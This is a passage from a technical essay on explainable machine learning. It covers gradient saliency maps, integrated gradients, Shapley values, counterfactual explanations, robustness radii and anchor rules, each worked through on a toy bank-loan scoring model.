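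Simonyan and colleagues expected the bright pixels to lie on the object, and tested this by entering a 2013 competition for locating objects in photographs. They used each map to draw a box around the supposed object. With five guesses allowed per picture, the method failed on 46.4% of the test images, compared with 29.9% for the winner, but Simonyan and colleagues had trained their network only on the names of objects, not their positions. The result shows that the maps contain information about where objects are. It doesn't show what the network relies on, since a network can also use the background.

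The maps also tend to be speckled, with bright pixels scattered across the picture. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) accepted that the speckle might accurately reflect how the network works, but suspected that the slopes fluctuate with tiny changes to the image. They moved in small steps from a photograph to a slightly noisy copy that a person could not tell from the original. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the slopes for a single pixel swung up and down.

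Their remedy, SmoothGrad, is to add random noise to the picture many times, compute a map for each copy, and average the maps:

smoothed map = (1/n) × sum of the maps for n noisy copies

Noise of 10–20% of the pixel range worked well, and they saw little improvement beyond about 50 copies. They judged this by eye on a random sample of 200 images, because there is no known correct map to compare with. This shows only that people find the smoothed maps clearer, which could be true even if the speckle were real.

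SmoothGrad leaves the slopes in the loan model at 0.5 and 0.8. The slope for income equals the value of savings, and random noise in savings averages out. Smoothing helps when slopes fluctuate, but the result describes a neighbourhood instead of a single point, and the analyst has to choose the neighbourhood's size. Some noisy copies can also fall outside the range of possible pixel values. *AdaptGrad* (2024) traces part of the remaining noise to these impossible pictures. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes SmoothGrad with every copy kept within the range.

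### A network made of flat pieces

The structure of the networks helps explain the fluctuations. Most image networks of that period used rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Such a network is made up of linear pieces, and its slopes stay the same across inputs that switch on the same units. When a unit switches on or off, the slopes can jump.

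A single ReLU is enough to show this. Suppose the bank scored applicants by the smaller of their two features instead of the product:

min(income, savings) = income − ReLU(income − savings)

This function has two pieces, which meet along the line where income equals savings. An applicant with income 0.50 and savings 0.51 has a slope of 1 for income and 0 for savings. If their income rises to 0.52, the slopes swap and the explanation reverses, although the score rises only from 0.50 to 0.51.

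*On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) shows that deep networks can have exponentially more linear pieces than shallow ones with the same number of units. In 2019, Ghorbani and colleagues showed that someone can exploit this instability. They searched for changes to a picture that were too small to notice and kept the predicted class the same, but rearranged the attribution map.

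Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, tried to train networks with larger pieces. Each unit's switching point is a flat boundary, as seen from inside the piece, so the piece is a polyhedron and its nearest edge is easy to find. If z is the number going into a unit, then

distance to the nearest edge = smallest value, over all units, of |z| / length of the gradient of z

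The model for the bank that uses the smaller feature has one unit, with z = income − savings. An applicant with income 0.8 and savings 0.5 has z = 0.3. The gradient of z is (1, −1), which has length √2, so the nearest edge is 0.3 / √2 ≈ 0.21 away. Within that distance, the gradient of the score predicts every change in the score exactly.

Lee and colleagues added a term to the training objective that rewards large distances, and tried it on networks that read handwritten digits:

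| Training | Accuracy | Median distance to the edge |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 0.0006 |
| With the new term | 98% | 0.0092 |
| With a stronger preference for large pieces | 97% | 0.0297 |

The distance grew about 15-fold with no loss of accuracy, and about 50-fold, from 0.0006 to 0.0297, with a loss of one percentage point. But it was very small to begin with. If pixels run from 0 to 1, 0.0006 is less than one grey level in one pixel, and 0.0297 is less than eight. In the ordinary network, each of the 10,000 test images lay in a different piece.

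The gain was also much smaller on a realistic network. For colour photographs with about 270,000 inputs, the distance required too much computation, so Lee and colleagues measured how much the gradient changed at random points near each photograph. The median change fell from 777 to 732, about 6%. Training can apparently make gradients steadier, but it did not come close to making one gradient valid across pictures that a person would call different.

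A large linear piece is also different from a stable region, because the decision can change within the piece. With the bank that uses the smaller feature and a threshold of 0.25, an applicant with income 1 and savings 0.3 is 0.49 from the nearest fold, but the bank would refuse them if their savings fell by just over 0.05, even though the slopes would stay the same. In the digit network with the largest pieces, Lee and colleagues found that some pieces contained both 1s and 7s.

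### When the slope is zero

Suppose a score rises from 0 to 1 as an input rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1 for any larger input. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the input is the only reason the score is 1 instead of 0. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) use this example in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* to argue that a plain gradient cannot be a good attribution. Similarly, when a classifier already gives a class a probability close to 1, a little more evidence barely raises it, so the gradient is close to zero.

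Baehrens and colleagues had noticed the problem in an example where a cluster of one class sits between two clusters of another. At the centre of the middle cluster, the slope is zero because the probability is at its peak. They suggested using second derivatives, which measure how the slopes change, to find the direction in which the prediction curves most. In the loan model, both slopes are zero at the corner where income and savings are both 0, but the second derivatives identify the diagonal, along which both features rise together. Second derivatives don't help where the function is completely flat, as in the example with an input of 2.

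Sundararajan and colleagues instead compare the case with a reference input that stands for the absence of any information, such as a black picture. Their method, integrated gradients, moves in a straight line from the reference to the case and averages the slope along the way:

attribution of feature j = (value in the case − value in the reference) × average slope for j along the line

In the flat example, starting from 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. The average slope is ½ and the distance is 2, so the attribution is their product, 1, which is the full change in the score. The attributions always add up to the score of the case minus the score of the reference, a property called completeness.

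For the loan applicant, the reference can be an applicant with no income and no savings. Along the line from the reference to the loan applicant, savings rise steadily from 0 to 0.5, so the slope for income averages 0.25. Multiplying this by the income of 0.8 gives a contribution of 0.2. The slope for savings rises from 0 to 0.8 and averages 0.4, and multiplying this by the savings of 0.5 also gives 0.2. The two contributions add up to the score of 0.40.

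Sundararajan and colleagues justify integrated gradients by its mathematical properties because they found no experiment that could distinguish a bad attribution from a bad model. They show that the method always gives the same attributions for two networks that compute the same function, while several earlier methods can give different ones. They also argue that it is the only method of its kind that treats interchangeable features equally. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the paper's uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) reports these counterexamples and then proves uniqueness from four other sets of requirements.

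The method depends on the reference. A black reference gives black pixels an attribution of zero, because they don't differ from it, so the method can't highlight a black ball on a white background. For a loan, there may be no natural reference. Lemhadri and colleagues add that integrated gradients only detects how the model behaves along the line from the reference to the input. If the score is the smaller of two inputs, and the line runs from (0, 0) to (1, 3), the first input is smaller all along the line and receives all of the attribution.

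### Sensitivity and attribution answer different questions

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference between gradients and attributions with a linear model. The model predicts someone's capital in ten years as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. The person has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. The slopes are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. But the first accounts for $105,000 of the final capital and the second for $10,000. Both rankings are correct, since the slopes are useful for deciding what to change and the contributions for explaining how the total came about.

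People have often compared sensitivities and attributions as if they were competing measures of the same thing. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) recommends comparing methods only with others of the same kind. In a regression experiment in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024), the gradient and SmoothGrad gave three features with linear effects a relevance of about 1 each, whatever their values were, which is correct for sensitivity but wrong for attribution.

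The best-known attributions apply Lloyd Shapley's rule, from the previous section, to the difference between one applicant's score and the average score. Lundberg and Lee made this popular in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which introduced SHAP. They showed that several existing methods have the same additive form, and that only one set of attributions of this form meets certain requirements.

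Suppose all the bank's customers are spread evenly over the square. Someone who knows nothing about the applicant would expect the average score, 0.25. The expected score changes as they learn each feature:

- If they learn the income of 0.8 first, they expect 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, a rise of 0.15. Learning the savings of 0.5 then changes nothing, because the score is 0.40.
- If they learn the savings first, they expect 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is no change. Learning the income then raises this to 0.40.

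Averaged over the two orders, the attribution is 0.15 for income and 0 for savings. The score responds most strongly to savings, but they get no credit because this applicant's savings are exactly average, and the average is the reference value. An attribution depends on both how strongly the score responds to a feature and how far the feature is from its reference value. If the applicant had savings of 0.6, the score would be 0.48, with 0.165 credited to income and 0.065 to savings.

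The zero is a sensible answer to why this applicant scores above average, but savings still matter. A fall of 0.1 in savings would lower the score by 0.08, while the same fall in income would lower it by 0.05, and a large enough fall in savings would lose the applicant the loan.

Most of the disagreement between the methods comes from the choice of reference:

| Method | Income | Savings | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
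| Gradient | 0.50 | 0.80 | no meaning |
| Gradient × feature value | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Integrated gradients from (0.5, 0.5) | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Shapley values against the uniform average | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Integrated gradients from (1, 1) | −0.15 | −0.45 | −0.60 |

Integrated gradients gives the same answer as Shapley values when the reference is an average applicant. When the reference is a perfect applicant, savings become the main reason for the shortfall. The common shortcut of multiplying each feature's gradient by its value gives attributions that add up to twice the score.

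The choice of method can also change the attributions. If a model's score is the smaller of its two inputs, the inputs are (1, 3) and the reference is (0, 0), Shapley values give each input ½, because the score rises only after both inputs have changed from their reference values. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one result is somewhat subjective. They add that Shapley values are much harder to compute, since the pixels of a 10,000-pixel picture can be changed in an astronomical number of orders, while integrated gradients needs 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

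No attribution method can always match both the effect of removing each feature alone and the effect of removing several together. Setting this applicant's income to 0 lowers the score by 0.40, setting their savings to 0 lowers it by 0.40, and setting both to 0 also lowers it by 0.40. Attributions of 0.40 each would match the separate effects but add up to 0.80. Ancona and colleagues prove that the attribution methods they study can match the effect of removing every possible group of features only if the model behaves linearly.

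### Maps of networks with random weights

A map can look convincing without depending on the network. An edge detector, for example, traces the outlines in a photograph without using a trained model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two checks. In the first, they replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared each new map with the original. In the second, they trained a network on pictures with shuffled labels, so that there was nothing real to learn. A map that explains the network should change a lot in both checks.

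Some methods produced maps that depended on neither the model nor the labels. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the tested methods fully passed, one of them the plain gradient. With shuffled labels, many methods still drew a sensible outline of a handwritten zero, although the network's predictions were no better than chance. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed. Smilkov and colleagues had found that it often gave the sharpest maps, so judging maps by their appearance had favoured a method that revealed little about the model.

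The checks have their own weaknesses. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* notes that numerical measures sometimes showed a change where the maps looked almost the same. This can easily happen with digits, because if a method multiplies the slopes by the pixel values, the black background always stays black and the outline of the digit remains even when the slopes have changed completely. The checks are also easy to pass. A method that turned the weights into meaningless speckle would pass, because new weights would give new speckle.

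Researchers still use the check on new designs. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to HiT, an image classifier built to show which patches of a picture contribute to its decision. Randomising the network changed HiT's maps substantially, which rules out the edge-detector problem for this model but does not show that the original maps were right.

### What an attribution can't reveal

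People often use attributions to answer questions about sensitivity. In a study of cancer trials, researchers took Shapley values close to zero as a sign that certain admission rules had no effect on the measured benefit of a treatment. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites this as an example of an inference that is unsafe in general, and the loan applicant's savings illustrate the problem.

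Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including integrated gradients and Shapley values. Linear here means that if a model adds up separate effects of its features, each feature gets the attribution it would get on its own. They prove that for any behaviour under small changes in one feature around the case, and any number as that feature's attribution, some model has both. To construct such a model, they keep its behaviour near the case fixed and change it farther away, where the reference lies, until the feature's attribution equals the chosen number.

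Suppose three banks score applicants only on savings, and each bank's customers have savings spread evenly from 0 to 1. The first bank's score equals savings, the second's is 1 − savings, and the third's is always 0.5. An applicant with savings of 0.5 scores 0.5 at every bank, which is also each bank's average score, so every complete method gives savings an attribution of 0. But more savings would raise the applicant's score at the first bank, lower it at the second, and not affect it at the third. If the first bank changed its formula only for people with savings above 0.6, the attribution could change even though the formula stayed the same near the applicant's savings.

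A user who sees only the attribution therefore cannot reliably tell whether the score is rising or falling. The user's worst-case chance of being right about a rising model and worst-case chance of being right about a falling one add up to at most 1, which a coin toss achieves. The theorem assumes that the possible models include functions made of a few linear pieces, as the class of ReLU networks does, and that the reference includes inputs outside the neighbourhood in question.

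The most natural defence of the attributions is that a worst case might be rare in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues examined this in two ways. For a simple family of one-feature formulas with a randomly chosen coefficient, they proved that the attribution has the wrong sign between a quarter and a half of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 test cases per network, they varied single features by up to 10% of their range to test whether raising the feature raised the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. Then they checked how well each method predicted the results.

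SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost all the experiments. On tabular data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a linear model to predictions around the case, sometimes did much better. On images, every method performed close to chance. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks trained on tabular data were simpler, so a slope remained valid farther from the case. The experiments also tested images one pixel at a time, and a single pixel may be too small for anyone to care about.

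Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, criticise Shapley values on different grounds, using classifiers small enough to list every output. One has three yes-or-no features. If the first is 1, the class is always 1, and otherwise the other two features decide between classes 0, 2 and 3. For the input (1, 0, 0), the first feature alone guarantees the prediction. Its Shapley value works out at −0.04, while the other two features, which make no difference once the first is fixed, get −0.17 and −0.29. The calculation averages class numbers as if class 3 were three times as much as class 1, which weakens the example, but it still shows that a feature can have a large attribution without helping to guarantee the prediction.

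Defenders of attributions can fairly reply that these results show a problem with one use of the method, not with the method itself. Shapley values correctly divide the difference between a prediction and an average among the features, and they were never meant to describe small changes. Bilodeau and colleagues accept that attributions are reliable for linear models, and they prove that the gradient always detects sensitivity if the changes are small enough. An analyst can also choose a reference close to the case being explained, and the theorem does not cover that choice. A practical problem remains, because many users want to know what would happen if a feature changed, and they cannot learn this from a complete attribution against a distant reference.

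For that question, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on many changed inputs and checking how the output changes. They calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether changing ten features by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. The test would give no false alarms and have a better than 90% chance of detecting a real effect. The calculation assumes a known limit on how steeply the model's output can change, and the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features changed together.

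## From 2017: counterfactuals and the distance to a different prediction

Running a model on many changed inputs, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, can show that a prediction changes. One can then ask how small a change is enough, which Wachter and colleagues formulated as an optimisation problem in 2017. Their method keeps the model fixed and searches for an input that gets a chosen target score while staying as close as possible to the original case.

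### Searching for the nearest counterfactual

If x is the case and x′ is a candidate counterfactual, the search minimises

λ × (score of x′ − target score)² + distance between x and x′

The first term penalises missing the target, and the second penalises moving far from the case. With a small λ, the search stops before it reaches the target, so Wachter and colleagues increase λ and repeat the search until the score is close enough. With a target of 0.25 and the distance they recommend, setting λ to 100 lowers the loan applicant's savings to about 0.344 and the score to 0.275, which is still an approval. Setting λ to 1,000 lowers the score to 0.2525. A bank that wanted a refusal would set the target slightly below 0.25.

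The distance they recommend divides the absolute change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how far its values typically lie from their median, and then adds up the results. Features that vary a lot among real people can therefore change more. Adding up absolute changes also tends to produce counterfactuals that are easier to communicate because they alter only a few features.

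If income and savings are spread evenly from 0 to 1, both have the same deviation, so the weights make no difference. Lowering savings alone to just below 0.3125 then gives the nearest refusal. Income alone would have to fall by more, to below 0.5. Under Euclidean distance, the nearest point on the boundary is instead at an income of about 0.726 and savings of about 0.344. This point is 0.172 from the applicant, compared with 0.1875 when only savings change.

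A badly chosen distance can give absurd results. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, then looked for the smallest change to each student's data that would give an average prediction. With unscaled Euclidean distance, one counterfactual had a grade average of −1.6. Grade averages vary over far fewer points than exam scores, so a change of several grade points counted as small. With the distance they recommend, the grade averages stayed the same and the exam scores changed by plausible amounts.

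For both Black students in the example, the counterfactual also changed their race to white, which revealed that the predictions depended on race. The counterfactuals for the three white students did not change their race, but race may still have affected their predictions, because a counterfactual reveals only some of the facts that a prediction depends on.

The paper's title describes its explanations as "without opening the black box". That is accurate for a student, who can use the counterfactual without knowing any of the 941 weights in this small network. It is less accurate for whoever computes the counterfactual, because the search follows the network's slopes, and calculating these normally requires access to the weights. Other search methods only need to run the model, but may need many more runs.

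### The largest stable ball

Imagine a disc around the loan applicant that grows until it touches the boundary between approval and refusal. It first touches at the nearest counterfactual, (0.726, 0.344). A smaller disc can't contain a refused applicant, because that applicant would be nearer than the nearest one. Any larger disc does contain refused applicants. The distance to the nearest counterfactual is therefore also the radius of the largest stable disc around the case, known as the robustness radius. (At a score of exactly 0.25 the bank still approves, so refusals begin just past the edge.)

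The same reasoning works with more features and with other distances. If income and savings may each move by up to the same amount, the disc becomes a square and the limit is about 0.128, where income is 0.672, savings are 0.372 and their product is 0.25.

Security researchers were already studying adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier give a different answer. The adversarial example with the smallest change is a nearest counterfactual. Wachter and colleagues point out this connection, but add that the standard attacks usually make tiny changes to many features, which is unhelpful in an explanation.

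A search can miss the nearest counterfactual, so the distance to any counterfactual it finds is only an upper limit on the radius. Guaranteeing stability requires a lower limit. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, derived one from the model's slopes. In its simplest form, the argument has three steps:

1. The applicant's margin, the gap between their score and the threshold, is 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15.
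2. If L is the greatest length of the gradient anywhere in the square, moving a distance d can change the score by at most L × d.
3. The score must fall by the whole margin before the bank refuses, so d must be at least margin / L.

The loan model's gradient is longest at the top right corner, where both slopes are 1 and its length is √2. The guaranteed radius is therefore 0.15 / √2 ≈ 0.106, while the true radius is 0.172. If both features may move by the same amount, the relevant slope is the sum of the two slopes, which is at most 2. The guaranteed radius is then 0.15 / 2 = 0.075, while the true radius is 0.128.

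These guarantees are cautious because they use the steepest slope in the whole square, which is at the corner, some distance from the applicant. Hein and Andriushchenko instead use the steepest slope inside the ball whose stability they want to guarantee. Within a distance of 0.139 from the loan applicant, the gradient is never longer than about 1.08, so the guaranteed radius increases to 0.15 / 1.08 ≈ 0.139. In their experiments, the local limits on the slope were up to eight times smaller than the global ones. If the score is linear, the slope is the same everywhere and the guaranteed radius is exact.

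The steepest slope of a large network is hard to find. Multiplying the most that each layer can amplify a change gives a valid upper limit, but for an ordinary network this limit is usually too high to be useful. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reviews networks designed so that no layer can amplify a change. One run of such a network gives both the prediction and a guaranteed radius. The approach works less well for transformers, the networks behind language models, because the steepness of their attention layers has no limit. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with guaranteed radii comparable to those of convolutional image networks.

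They also stress that such a guarantee shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a network is confidently wrong about a case, the guarantee means it will be wrong about all the neighbouring inputs too.

*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) names two other ways to get a lower limit. One uses a verifier, which a later section describes. The other, randomised smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote. It works with any classifier, but it requires many runs and its guarantee holds only with a chosen probability.

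### What one counterfactual leaves out

A robustness radius is the distance to the nearest point where the prediction changes, and the same limit is used in every direction. The largest stable disc around the loan applicant covers about 9% of the square, although the model approves applicants in 40% of it. The point where income and savings are both 1 is 0.54 from the applicant, more than three times the radius, and the model approves every point on the path to it. The nearest counterfactual shows the smallest change that leads to a refusal, but not that the applicant would still be approved with more income or savings.

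A counterfactual that changes one feature can also make the other seem irrelevant. Someone told "If your savings had been below 0.3125, the bank would have refused" doesn't learn that a low enough income would have had the same effect. One remedy is to give several counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues start the search from several random points and keep the different ones it finds. Later methods search for a varied set directly. In *Beyond Individualized Recourse*, Rawal and Lakkaraju (2020) mention one by Mothilal and colleagues that follows slopes and another by Dandl and colleagues that uses a genetic algorithm.

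More counterfactuals show more of the boundary, but they don't establish which inputs are safe. For example, an income above 0.5 and savings above 0.3125 don't guarantee a loan, since the bank refuses the first section's applicant, who has an income of 0.55 and savings of 0.35.

### Counterfactuals that describe no real person

The nearest input with a different prediction may be one that could never occur. Wachter and colleagues warn that this is especially likely with images, where a change too small to see can produce a picture slightly outside the range of real photographs. For tabular data, they used simple fixes, such as keeping each feature within the range of the training data and allowing race to take only its two recorded values.

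Such limits still allow impossible combinations of features. Among the methods that Rawal and Lakkaraju review, one favours counterfactuals that resemble typical members of the target class. Another, FACE, requires a path from the case to the counterfactual that passes only through regions with plenty of real data. More recent work often models the data itself. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), for example, trains a normalizing flow, a network that learns how inputs are distributed and can generate new examples.

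Even a plausible counterfactual may be impossible to reach, or may have side effects. A person who changes jobs to earn more might have to spend their savings on moving house. Wachter and colleagues deliberately leave out such causal links. They argue that accurate causal models are difficult to build and explain, and that people can also use counterfactuals to look for mistakes in their records. This is a good defence when someone is checking whether the bank recorded the wrong income, but a much weaker one when the counterfactual serves as advice, because following it may also change other inputs to the model.

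### When the model changes

A refused applicant may take a year to save the recommended amount, and by then the bank may have retrained its model. Suppose someone with an income of 0.8 and savings of 0.25 is told that savings of 0.3125 would be enough. If the bank has raised its threshold from 0.25 to 0.27 by the time they reach that amount, they now need 0.3375 and are refused again. The nearest counterfactual lies on the boundary, so even a tiny shift of the boundary in the wrong direction makes it fail.

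Researchers therefore look for counterfactuals that remain valid after such changes. According to *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026), most of them want the closest input that has at least a chosen probability of a favourable outcome under a future model drawn at random from a given set. They disagree about which models belong in the set.

Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, tested how much this matters. They trained five networks on each of four datasets and made 200 changed versions of every network, 25 for each of eight kinds of change. These included retraining on resampled data, starting from new random weights, using a different architecture, and slightly altering the existing weights. Then they checked how many counterfactuals from the original network still worked. These are some of the results for HELOC, a dataset of applications for home-equity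 credit:

| Method | How it prepares for a changed model | Still valid | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | It doesn't | 52.1% | 0.435 |
| APΔS | Tries random small changes to the weights | 94.7% | 0.363 |
| BetaRCE | Tries a sample of retrained models | 97.8% | 0.920 |
| RNCE | Proves validity for all small changes to the weights | 99.2% | 0.948 |
| RobX, balanced | Requires steady predictions around the counterfactual | 100.0% | 0.959 |
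| RobX, strict | The same, with a higher requirement | 100.0% | 1.367 |

Across the four datasets, between 52% and 68% of the counterfactuals from the 2017 method remained valid, not far above the 50% expected if the boundary were equally likely to move either way. At least 99.9% of RobX's counterfactuals remained valid on every dataset, but they required larger changes. On HELOC, its strict version required about three times as much change as the 2017 method.

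On the four datasets, the closest counterfactuals came from APΔS rather than the 2017 method, even though Kostrzewa and Zięba measured distance in almost the same way as Wachter and colleagues recommend. This confirms that the distance to a counterfactual found by a search can be well above the true robustness radius.

APΔS appears to offer a good trade-off on HELOC, but its success depends on how the model changes. On a breast cancer dataset, 94% of its counterfactuals remained valid after small changes to the weights, but only 11% did after the network was retrained from new random weights. Its guarantee covers only the first kind of change, which altered 0.95% of predictions on average, compared with 4.9% for retraining on resampled data. RNCE's guarantee is similarly narrow. Its counterfactuals also held up well under retraining, but Kostrzewa and Zięba point out that the guarantee doesn't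 cover this.

RobX puts the counterfactual in a stable region of its own. It adds random noise to a candidate and checks that the favourable prediction stays high and steady. If it doesn't, RobX moves the candidate towards a training example that passes this check. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a related approach that offers people a region of counterfactuals, so they don't have to reach one exact point.

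Other methods let the user choose how cautious to be. The normalizing-flow method has a single setting, the average probability that a group of models must assign to the desired class. *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (2026) proves a limit on how far a model can change before a counterfactual may stop working.

All these methods make the applicant do more so that the bank can change its model freely. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* objects that this puts the entire burden on the individual. The objection seems fair. Many models often fit the same data about equally well, so a bank could choose a new one under which its earlier advice still works. It could also promise to honour that advice for a fixed period.

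### Summaries made from many counterfactuals

A bank that wants to know whether its model treats groups differently would learn little from reading thousands of counterfactuals. Rawal and Lakkaraju's method, AReS, therefore compresses them into a short list of rules. Each rule specifies a group of refused people, their current situation and a recommended change.

For the loan model, three rules are enough:

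- If income is at least 0.5 and savings are lower, raise savings to 0.5.
- If savings are at least 0.5 and income is lower, raise income to 0.5.
- If both are below 0.5, raise both to 0.5.

Every refused applicant who follows these rules gets a loan. But the rules often require a larger change than necessary. Someone with an income of 1 and savings of 0.2 needs savings of only 0.25, while the first rule requires 0.5. More rules would reduce this excess but make the summary harder to read.

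AReS tries to balance these aims. It rewards rules that work, apply to many people, and require small changes to features that are easy to change. It also limits the number of rules and their length. To decide which features are easy to change, it uses experts' answers to questions such as whether income is harder to change than the number of bank accounts. (In the experiments, Rawal and Lakkaraju replaced these answers with random numbers, so the reported costs say little about real effort.)

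The tests of AReS used data about credit, bail and reoffending. For a neural network trained on the credit data, its recommended changes worked for 78% of refused people, compared with 50% for FACE. For a random forest trained on the same data, AReS was again the best of the four methods, but its recommended changes worked for only 40%. Accuracy stopped improving once the list reached about 10 to 15 rules.

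The summaries did help people notice unfairness. Rawal and Lakkaraju built a model that made members of one racial group change twice as many features as others, then showed 21 people either an AReS summary or averaged individual advice. About 90% of those who saw the summary noticed the bias, compared with 20% of the others. This test favoured AReS because the biased model was a list of rules in the same form as the summary. The gap was smaller with a biased neural network (89% against 44%), and there was no difference with a simple logistic regression model.

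### Does stability at sampled points say anything about the whole model?

The usual summary of robustness radii is robust accuracy, which Brau and colleagues define as the probability that a random input is both correctly classified and stable within a chosen distance. Researchers estimate it from a set of test cases.

Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, argue that this practice is misguided. They start from a simple proof that no classifier with real-valued features that assigns at least two classes can be stable around every input, at any distance above zero. On a line from an input in one class to an input in another, the predicted class must change somewhere, so two inputs on the line can be arbitrarily close together and still get different predictions.

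Their example is a classifier with one feature and five training points. Its class changes at about 0.6946, and the nearest training point is 0.7. Someone who checked only the training points would conclude that no change smaller than 0.0054 alters the class, but at 0.6946 an arbitrarily small change can alter it. They also examined 13 binarized neural networks that classify images. For each one, a solver took less than three minutes to find two inputs that differed in a single feature but received different classes. The solver could choose any input, so these pairs may not have resembled real pictures.

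Izza and Marques-Silva conclude that efforts to certify robustness are futile, and that any classifier declared robust after tests at sampled points is certainly not robust. The proof is sound, but the conclusion depends on what "robust" means. In the loan model, about 2% of all possible applicants are within 0.01 of the boundary, so the model is stable at that distance for about 98% of applicants but not for all. A random sample can estimate that percentage well, and a guarantee for one applicant holds whether or not the model is stable for others.

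The percentage depends on where the sample comes from. In reply to the defence of sampling, Izza and Marques-Silva argue that a dataset covers a negligible part of the possible inputs, and that unlikely inputs can still occur. These objections matter most if someone is deliberately looking for weak points. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) also acknowledges that stability around some inputs doesn't imply stability around unseen ones. In *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) keep the statistical approach but first specify which inputs are meaningful, then estimate how robustness varies across them.

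Another reply is to demand stability only where the model is confident. In *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024) require that if a network's confidence in its classification of an input exceeds a chosen level, all inputs within a given distance get the same class. Uncertain inputs near the boundary therefore do not count as failures. They also describe an earlier method that lets the classifier abstain when its two highest probabilities are too close.

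The bank could use the slope bound to decide when to abstain. A change of size 0.01 can move the score by at most 0.01 × √2 ≈ 0.014. If the bank sent every applicant with a score between 0.236 and 0.264 to a human, no change of that size could turn an automatic approval into an automatic refusal. This guarantee covers every possible applicant, and only about 4% of the square would need a human decision.

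Proving such a property for a neural network is much harder, because a verifier has to compare all pairs of nearby inputs. The largest networks in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) had 500 ReLU units, compared with 15 for earlier methods. The paper also introduces a weaker requirement, because even networks that seemed safe could fail the original one. Under it, two nearby inputs count as a failure only if the network is confident about both and gives them different classes.

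*A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) observes that there is still no agreed definition of robustness for a whole model. Explaining a single prediction doesn't require one, because the case is already known and the explanation only has to describe how the model behaves around it. Izza and Marques-Silva themselves see a use for robustness tools in explaining predictions, since a program that can find an adversarial example, or prove that none exists, can also work out which features are enough to guarantee a prediction.

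## From 2018: rules, boxes and polytopes found by sampling

The largest stable disc around the loan applicant leaves out most approved applicants because it has the same limit in every direction. A shape that extends further in the safe directions can cover more of them. Since 2018 researchers have tried if-then rules, boxes, and polytopes, which are shapes with flat sides. Most of their methods run the model on many inputs, without using its internals, and search for a shape in which the prediction always, or nearly always, stays the same.

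### Rules that anchor a prediction

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) defines an anchor as a list of conditions that the case satisfies and that almost guarantee its prediction, whatever the other features are. In one example, a network classifies sentences about films as positive or negative. For "This movie is not bad", the anchor is the words "not" and "bad". If a sentence contains both, changing the other words hardly ever changes the prediction.

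The definition requires a way of generating varied inputs. Let z be a random input from this source, x the case, f the model and A the rule. A is an anchor if x satisfies it and

P( f(z) = f(x), given that z satisfies A ) ≥ τ

The probability on the left is the rule's precision. The rule's coverage is the share of all generated inputs that satisfy it. Ribeiro and colleagues set the target τ to 0.95 and, among the rules that reach it, prefer the one with the greatest coverage.

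Suppose the bank's customers are spread evenly over the square. If we hold the applicant's income at 0.8 and draw savings at random, the bank approves whenever savings are at least 0.3125, so the precision is 0.69. If we hold savings at 0.5 instead, income has to be at least 0.5, so the precision is 0.50. Only a rule that holds both fixed reaches a precision of 0.95, but that rule covers only this applicant.

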